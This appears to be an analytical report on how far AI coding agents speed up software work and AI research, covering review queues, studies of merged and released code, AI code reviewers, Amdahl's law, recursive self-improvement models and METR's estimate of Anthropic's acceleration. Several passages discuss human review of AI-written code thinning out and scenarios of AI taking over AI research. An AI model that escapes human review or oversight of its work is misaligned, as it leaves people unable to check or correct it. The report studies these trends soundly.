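If the reviewers find 40 faults, the model finds 60 and 30 of these are the same, the estimated total N is about 80. Together they find 70, so about ten would remain. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the same easy faults, as Knight and Leveson's result suggests, the formula underestimates N and more than ten faults probably remain.

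## How much of the faster coding survives review and release?

Reviewers and models both miss faults, but most companies still want somebody to review a change before merging it into the shared codebase. The reviewer has to judge what tests can't, such as whether the change will be awkward to build on later.

Suppose a developer needs 6 hours to write a change and a colleague needs 2 hours to review it, for a total of 8 hours. An agent that makes the writing ten times faster cuts the total to 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 hours. The work finishes about three times as fast, and review takes 77% of the new total. Even if writing took no time, the total would still be 2 hours.

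This assumes that the reviewer is free when the change arrives. If writing speeds up, more changes arrive and some have to wait. Let λ be the average number that arrive each day and μ the average number that one reviewer can handle. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision, in days:

T = 1/(μ − λ)

If a reviewer can handle 8 changes a day, each change takes an average of a quarter of a day to get through the queue and review when 4 arrive daily, a full day when 7 arrive, and two and a half days when 7.6 arrive. At 8 or more, the queue keeps growing. The company can then find more reviewers, let reviewers read less carefully, merge some changes without human review, or have software do part of the reviewing.

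### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business-software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set engineers the target of doubling the number of pull requests they merged within a year by using AI. The firm put no limit on their use of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

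The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, since everyone faced the same target. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

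The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the estimates ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest were not significant at the 5% level. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and reviewers got larger changes as well as more of them.

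In total, the firm's developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the way they reviewed changed:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
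| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Together with the rise in volume, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with no written comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled. This doesn't prove that nobody read them, since a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

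Delays were longest for pull requests on which people still wrote review comments. Before the surge, 90% of these merged within about 63 hours of the first commit. That limit peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered faster, mainly because more of them bypassed this kind of review. After the target date, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

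Open-source projects seem to show the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. One explanation it offers is that agents get narrower tasks, which take less effort to review. The comparison by He and colleagues partly controls for this difference in tasks by holding the author and the size of the change constant.

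Estimates of how much code skips review also depend on how researchers count. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a rate for each project and found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. The two papers used different samples, and a few busy projects can dominate a count of pull requests. Among projects that did merge changes without review, maintainers seemed to consider the risk, skipping review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

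### What a flat revert rate can hide

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have undone many changes that obviously broke the product.

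It is weaker evidence about less obvious faults. The revert rate is roughly

r = f × d × u

where f is the share of merged changes with a serious fault, d is the share of those faults that somebody discovers during the study, and u is the share of discovered faults that developers undo instead of patching. Suppose f is 4% and both d and u are 50%. The revert rate is then 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% while the share of faults discovered falls to 25%, the revert rate is still 1%.

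People could plausibly find fewer problems when fewer of them read the code. A poor division of the program into parts might not cause a revert for years, if ever. The drop in rollbacks that Google's Pichai reported has the same limitation, since rollbacks count only problems that have been found.

The firm's bug-fix pull requests grew faster than its other pull requests. At the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Without access to the firm's list of reported bugs, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

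The researchers checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were apparently just busier. The check leaves out fixes by colleagues and can't show whether a fix touched the same files. The study also has no data on outages or on how hard the code was to maintain, and the researchers say they can't rule out that quality suffered.

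### From lines of code to releases

Merged code still has to go into a release, a packaged version of the software with a version number. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of the extra code was released.

The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. A comparison with current non-users could have been misleading, because some may have been using AI privately. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and for agents that work under a developer's supervision.

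| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Commits rose by about 140% without agents that work on their own and by 180% with them, compared with 30% for releases. Demirer and colleagues report no separate release effect for these agents, so comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the loss between commits and releases.

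The release figure is also the least certain. People may adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To gauge this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other was followed by a 23% rise, some of which may have been a real benefit. A bias of that size would matter far more for the 20% rise in releases than for the 109% rise in commits. The effect on releases also varied by tool, with a 29% rise among people who adopted Claude Code and hardly any among those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex.

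Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort. If earlier output grows by a factor A while later human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on earlier output, and ρ depends on how easily that output can replace human effort. The results fit ρ = −3, which means earlier output replaces human effort poorly. If θ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the earlier output would raise the next stage's output by 21%. Multiplying the earlier output by ten would raise it by 26%, and no amount of extra code could raise it much further.

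The model fits the data, but the data don't show that reviewers are the cause. Lines of code may rise so much partly because AI writes longer programs. Teams may also publish on a fixed schedule and put more into each release, which a count of releases would miss. Other delays come from deciding what to build and when it is ready for users.

In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although most of the marketplaces gained new apps faster than before. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study covers only public code and adopters up to December 2025, and has not been peer reviewed.

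### What the randomized trials measured

Timing whole tasks avoids the problem of counting code, because the time includes checking and correcting what the AI wrote. METR did this in a randomized trial with early-2025 tools. The blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks. They took 19% longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

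The slowdown is weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026, but it still shows that developers can misjudge even whether AI is helping them. According to the same post, METR's later estimates could not reliably establish how large the current gains are.

A trial like this gets harder to run once developers depend on AI, because they must agree to do some of their work without it. If those who benefit most refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks they least want to do without AI, the trial will underestimate the gain. It is also hard to measure the time spent on each task when one person supervises several agents at once, because the hours overlap.

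METR's participants knew their codebases well, which may have left AI less to add. In one firm, He and colleagues found something similar. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could be chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the reason.

### Whether AI can do the reviewing

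If agents could review code as well as they write it, the review queue might disappear. To test how well agents review, researchers find a bug that developers have already fixed, trace it to the pull request that introduced it, and give an agent that pull request to review. They then check whether the agent's comments identify the bug.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 of these tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from the private code of one large company. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with almost no supervision. Each agent could explore the code as it stood at the time but wasn't told whether it contained a bug. The agent ranked its findings by severity, and three language models voted on whether any of the top five described the known bug.

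On the open-source tasks, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the Opus 5 agent found 79.6% of those. The other half surfaced only after the merge, and the agent found 64.2% of them. So it would have added a lot to the original reviews, but a project that relied on it alone would have missed about a fifth of the bugs that reviewers caught.

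Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that can't be understood from the changed lines alone. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's private code. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that require more knowledge of the project. The models also may have seen the public projects and their later fixes in training, but they can't have trained on the private code.

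The agents spent most of their time reading and rarely ran the code, and some relied on misleading comments in it. A prompt that encouraged more exploration improved results by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more, while using several agents together improved them by 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

A reviewer should find bugs without wasting the programmer's time, because unhelpful comments lengthen the queue. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured both the share of known bugs that a system finds and the share of its comments that are useful. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, though 78% of its comments were useful. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' higher figure, because those systems used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and were tested on different bugs.

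Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms its engineers would have had to read.

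A better reviewer can still let more bugs through if there is more code to review. Suppose 100 changes a week contain 5 serious bugs, and human reviewers catch 3. Agents then raise the number of changes to 300 a week, with bugs just as common. An AI reviewer that catches 72% of the 15 serious bugs lets about 4 through, up from 2. The AI reviewer may also share the misunderstandings of the AI that wrote the code.

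An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily save people time either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews led expert developers to find a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones, and saved no time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company. Developers there acted on many of the automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close. The tools in these studies may have been weaker than today's best.

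*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers altogether. Its most direct evidence is the rise in SWE-bench scores from about 1.7% to more than 70%. But the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed that benchmark's tests. Yang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because they measure reviewing itself and show rapid improvement. However, they leave out the parts of review that are hardest to score, such as judging whether the change belongs in the project.

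Late in He and colleagues' study, the firm began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. Instead of reading each of these changes, somebody there had to set a rule for which ones qualified. That takes far less time, but a mistake in the rule affects every change it lets through.

### From ordinary firms to AI laboratories

Anthropic also reports that "human code review has become a new bottleneck" as its staff produce more code. The pressure on reviewers is probably greater there than at He and colleagues' firm, because code per engineer has grown eightfold since 2024, compared with about 2.4-fold at the firm. If Anthropic's engineers spent 10% of their time in 2024 reading each other's code, reading eight times as much with the same care would take 80% of their time.

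*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request. This may mean people pay less attention, or that AI writes more lines to do the same job. AI-written pull requests also got a human review less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted the weight given to each contributor. The code that trains leading models is usually private, and people may review it quite differently.

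AI laboratories could also keep more of the speedup than ordinary firms. Much of their code is new, and He and colleagues found the largest gains in new code. A lot of research code also never needs a release. A script that runs one experiment is useful once it gives researchers a result they can trust, so counting releases would leave out its value.

Researchers have to check a script's results, because a faulty script can produce a believable wrong answer, and a fault in training code can affect every model trained with it. An AI laboratory therefore has good reason to review some code more carefully than an ordinary firm would, and the extra review uses up part of the time saved by faster coding.

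Anthropic could show how much of the speedup survives by publishing the kind of data that He and colleagues used. The most useful figures would be how long changes wait for review, how many get a written comment from a person, and how often they later need repair. Separate figures for training code and for experiments would matter most, because that work differs most from what ordinary firms do.

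## How far do these limits slow AI's acceleration of its own development?

When agents write the code, several other jobs still take about as long as before: reviewing the code, waiting for experiments to finish, working out what the results mean and deciding what to try next. These jobs limit how much faster the whole project can go. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described the same limit in computers that can run only some of their work faster. His argument led to a formula called Amdahl's law, which applies to any project where only part of the work speeds up.

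Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a share f of the work becomes s times faster. That share now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole project becomes

G = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. For the change that took 6 hours to write and 2 to review, f is 0.75. Writing it ten times faster gives a G of about 3.1, and writing it instantly would give 4.

Two figures from Anthropic can serve as an illustration. Staff who used its most capable internal model reported that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models are rising 1.9 times as fast as they used to. With s = 12 and G = 1.9,

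f = (1 − 1/1.9) / (1 − 1/12) ≈ 0.52

So the company would get a speedup of 1.9 if AI made about half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. This isn't a measurement of f, because the 12 is the staff's opinion of their own productivity, while the 1.9 compares two growth rates of a benchmark index. The staff also rated their work as a whole, whereas s applies only to the part that AI speeds up.

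In this illustration, making agents faster adds little once the slow half of the work takes up most of the time. If agents did their 52% of the work instantly, G would rise only from 1.9 to 2.07. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half the productivity gain. With s = 6 and the same f, G is 1.76, so doubling everyone's reported productivity would have made the company only 8% faster. Cutting the slow share from 48% to 24% would raise G much more, to 3.3.

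Measurement, software architecture and edge cases all keep work in the slow share, because somebody has to judge changes that can't be evaluated with tests. They can also add new work. If people spend a tenth of the original project time correcting agents' mistakes, the new total is 0.48 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.62, and G drops to 1.6.

### How the slow share can shrink

Amdahl's law treats the division between fast and slow work as fixed, but a company can change it, most obviously by having agents take over more tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

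A company can also replace a slow step with a larger number of fast ones. For example, the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment tried many ideas that were quick to test instead of choosing a few good ones. Some slow steps can overlap, as when agents prepare the next ten experiments while one is running. A company can also drop a step, as the firm in He and colleagues' study did when it merged more changes without human review. Dropping a step saves time immediately, but repairs may use up some of that time later.

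The share of work that remains slow is shrinking unevenly. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical tasks between August and October, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They still struggled with research judgement, software quality and planning experiments. Work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. These weaknesses resemble the three difficulties examined here, so the work that remains slow seems to be the hardest to check.

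How much a researcher gains also depends on the value of the extra code. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did before 2025, and Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several economic models to estimate how much this raises a researcher's total output. In all of them, coding agents alone more than double it. But he assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which the studies of agents' code call into question. If half of the added code were padding or repairs, the useful increase would be well below eightfold. Kwa presents the estimate as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Even if a researcher's output doubles, models may not improve twice as fast.

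### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Amdahl's law gives the size of one speedup. Whether that speedup leads to another depends on how much a better model helps to build the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as people or computing power.

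They start with algorithmic efficiency, A. It doubles when developers can reach the same capabilities with half the training compute. By one measure, the training time needed to match the early model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Let I be the improvement that researchers add to A each year. Three links then matter:

- a is the percentage change in I when A rises by 1%, with capabilities held fixed. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, but they also use up the easy ideas.
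- b is the percentage change in the model's capabilities when A rises by 1%.
- c is the percentage change in I when capabilities rise by 1%, because a better model is a better research assistant.

Economists call such percentages elasticities. The last two form a loop, in which greater efficiency produces a better model and the better model finds more efficiency. Its strength is their product, so the total is

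E = a + b × c

Acceleration in efficiency sustains itself if E is above 1. The growth rate of efficiency is I/A, so if A doubles and I also doubles, efficiency grows at the same rate as before. If I more than doubles, growth speeds up.

In an invented example, a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, so E is 0.8. After efficiency grows tenfold, its growth rate is 63% of its starting value. If only c changes, to 0.9, meaning that a better model helps more with research, E is 1.12 and the same tenfold gain leaves the growth rate 32% above its starting value.

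The difficulties in this report act mainly on c. A new model may write better code than the last one, but if people still take as long to decide whether the code is an improvement, research speeds up less. Whitfill and Cunningham call this link the most uncertain one. It can also change over time, so a loop can accelerate for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could weaken the link, including a shortage of human labour if agents help with only some parts of research, for instance because they lack "taste".

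In industries from farming to semiconductors, a alone has been well below 1, which is why steady progress there has required ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found it too low without the help of AI. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close the full loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, research productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and fourfold at 15%.

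Whitfill and Cunningham's figure of 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own speedup, so it could easily be too high. But Whitfill and Cunningham also see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. They call their calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An AI company can also speed up a great deal while E is below 1. The condition describes a case where people and compute stop growing, but companies add both every year. Going from almost no AI help to a lot can also double the pace, even if that doubling doesn't lead to another. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't show which of these is happening.

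### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their assessment on November 5. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave the team internal data on unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on agents and merged code, and the team held about 15 interviews.

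The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It also formed an overall judgement from everything it had seen, and its estimates differ with the method:

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
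| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained about as much in one year as they used to gain in two. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

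The first explanation matters because the estimate is a ratio, so a low figure for the earlier period raises it. In a hypothetical example, the index rose by 8 points a year in the earlier period and by 15.2 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier models had really been improving by 10 points a year, the ratio would be 1.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

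METR's estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. It is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 given in Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

METR had reason to expect a lower number because research usually has diminishing returns and progress in AI has depended on growing compute. A marked acceleration would therefore have needed a notable increase in something else. Team members still disagree about the result, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of the report's text. Most of those who worked on the project now think a doubling is likely.

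Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so readers can't check how the team reached its conclusion. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who saw it might not have been able to tell whether the conclusion was right.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day of publication. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. In the same statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". METR had also compared Anthropic's published August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report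 "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. The other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and AI's share has grown since.

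METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which would rule it out as the explanation for the acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. Both findings can be right, because a company can spend more on experiments, data and staff while its training compute grows at the usual rate.

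Better training methods are another possible explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But METR's baseline, which runs to October 2025, already includes the first generations of these models, so they can explain less of METR's 1.9 than of an acceleration measured from 2023.

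The staff surveys are much weaker evidence than the scores. They were informal Slack polls, and METR thought people had put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier survey at Anthropic for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

OpenAI asked its researchers a more useful question: what would they give up to keep the best coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, the agents multiply output per person by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This estimate is still based on opinion, and it comes from a different company. But a question about trade-offs makes people consider the whole team's work, including the parts that agents don't speed up, and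 the result is much closer to METR's 1.9 than to 12.

People also remain in charge of the work at Anthropic, where staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. METR concluded, as McCandlish puts it, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but it saw some signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

### Why well-specified tasks can miss the difficulties

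METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where somebody has already decided what counts as success and a program or an answer key can usually check it. Measuring better code, choosing architecture and handling edge cases are difficult mostly where success isn't defined or can't be checked this way. An automatically scored benchmark gives full marks to code that passes its tests, even if a maintainer would reject the code, its design will be hard to extend, or it fails in a case the tests don't cover.

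Models could therefore improve twice as fast on the index without improving twice as fast at the work that takes up people's time. Cunningham and colleagues draw this distinction between narrow capabilities, such as making a training program run faster, and broad ones. If only the narrow ones accelerate, AI may finish one kind of research quickly and then have to wait for people to do the rest.

The way companies train their models makes this more likely. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to apply where success is ill defined or takes a long time to confirm. Both are true of choosing a research direction. A possible example of the result is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, describes in *AI #197* as more intelligent than its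 predecessor but less useful in many ways. That is one user's impression, but a benchmark index can miss this sort of change.

The index could also err in the other direction. METR notes that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on a benchmark has little room left to raise its score, yet people may now trust it with work they used to do themselves.

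The 1.9 figure also already reflects any slowdown the three difficulties caused at Anthropic. Its researchers dealt with imperfect tests, tangled code and unexpected failures throughout the year, and its models still gained on the index at about twice the old rate. So the difficulties haven't prevented a large speedup on tasks with clear answers. They may have reduced it, but the total doesn't show whether they did.

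METR tried to fill part of this gap two weeks later. In its November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research, including judgement. The models failed to design evaluations that METR's staff found useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who had given agents open-ended research questions, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

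Neither task is the same as choosing a software architecture, and weak results on two tasks don't establish a general limit. But these results, like OpenAI's figures, suggest that progress is faster where success is easy to check.

Measuring judgement also takes more expert labour as models improve. To place a month-long task on the time-horizon scale, METR needs skilled people, preferably several, to spend a month on it. If the result has no answer key, other experts have to read and score every attempt. According to *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed using the perplexity of its models before their final training as an indicator instead. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. It needs no human baseline or answer key, but it is another way to express the loss, so it shares the loss's weaknesses as a proxy.

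### Lambert's losses

Lambert accepts that AI is improving itself but expects the process to lose efficiency as it grows. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that a runaway loop can happen only if AI is able to keep improving itself, each generation brings a larger gain than the last, and friction doesn't build up. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions.

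He also argues that each additional agent contributes less than the one before. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents at once, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could for 300. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions, as the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment did when they all started from the same instructions. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues likewise found tasks that all 30 of their agents failed.

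Lambert would predict the contrast between a 12-fold gain for individuals and a 1.9-fold gain for the company, although the comparison supports him only if the 12-fold figure is roughly right. His forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential" is harder to test because the result depends on the unit of measurement. Naam cites a rule of thumb that every five ECI points double a model's 80% time horizon. If models gain 15 points a year, progress is linear on the index, but the time horizon grows eightfold each year.

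A clearer test is whether the index keeps getting steeper. So far METR has found one change of slope, with about a year of data after it. That fits a company that moved once to a faster rate and will stay there, as Lambert's argument would suggest, but it fits continued acceleration equally well. METR saw evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which favours continued acceleration, but it is too early to rely on this. If next year's rate is still about twice the old one, Lambert's account will look better. A rate of three or four times the old one would be hard to reconcile with it.

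### Naam's figures from real work

Naam thinks forecasts of runaway progress overestimate what AI does in practice. Using Anthropic's index, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. Naam compares such estimates with OpenAI's and Google's records of actual work, where agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks measured in minutes. He finds an even larger gap, more than a hundredfold, between those records and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. He also finds that the gap grew between June and October.

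OpenAI's published success rates make it possible to check this. If typical tasks in its two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the time-horizon formula gives these estimates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

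The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, only slightly slower than the four months estimated from METR's benchmark tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, as we would expect if rare cases and missing information cause many of the remaining failures.

These estimates are rough because each curve is based on two numbers, and the 80% values extend it to tasks far shorter than those in the table. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved. But the figures suggest that Naam is right about reliability and would have found faster progress if he had looked at 50% success.

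The loop could be strong even if agents have a short time horizon. Suppose a task takes a researcher two hours, and an agent gets it right half the time. The researcher spends 15 minutes checking the agent's work and does the task herself if the agent failed. On average, she spends 0.25 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 hours per task, so she works 1.6 times as fast. If checking takes an hour, the average is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 hours and the agent saves no time. The benefit depends as much on how long checking takes as on how often the agent succeeds. This may be how AI can speed up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, even though similar agents at OpenAI finish long tasks alone less than half the time.

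Naam also objects that Anthropic publishes far less detail than OpenAI. This limits his own argument, because he can show how agents perform at OpenAI and Google but not at Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

### Mowshowitz's open road

Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion from METR's report. He writes in thezvi that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way" and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year off. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear. He notes that the result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

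Mowshowitz thinks progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, while Naam says the scenario is wrong by a factor of more than 100. Mowshowitz is referring to how much AI speeds up AI research, and Naam to the length of task that AI completes on its own. If AI can double the pace of research while it is still mainly an assistant, the scenario may have been right about the speedup and wrong about task length.

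METR reported no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, which covers evaluation, software design and research judgement only as far as they hold back algorithmic progress. METR also changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it has no confidence in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view. The finding is therefore a weak basis for predicting that nothing will hinder progress.

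By Amdahl's law, if agents stay 12 times faster at the work they help with, they would have to help with 87% of all the work to make development five times faster overall, and with 98% to make it ten times faster. Faster agents would lower these shares, but only to 80% and 90% even if they worked instantly.

The slow share is getting smaller. Todd extrapolates from the rising share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads and projects nearly full automation by the end of 2027. This assumes the remaining work is as easy to hand over as the work Claude already does. If companies automate the easiest tasks first, as is sensible, the last fifth will take longer than Todd projects. A new model with much better judgement could change this quickly, but METR has so far seen no sign of one in its tests of public models.

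### Compute as a rival limit

A shortage of computing power could slow the loop even if agents had excellent judgement, because they would still have to wait for experiments, and a company can run only as many as its chips allow. According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress in algorithms has historically depended on growth in compute, which may be limited by electricity, capital or the wider economy. They consider it unsettled whether better models can make up for fewer experiments. An agent that designs more informative experiments needs fewer of them, but some questions about large models can be answered only by training one.

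This limit seems to affect OpenAI's researchers, who would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their agents, but only 30% of its compute. The agents also use a lot of compute themselves. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000. For each of the heaviest tenth of users, the cost was at least $23,000 a day.

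People also decide how to divide the compute. Lambert expects this to keep causing delays, because no company is likely to let agents spend billions of dollars' worth of compute unsupervised. He considers it a smaller obstacle than the others.

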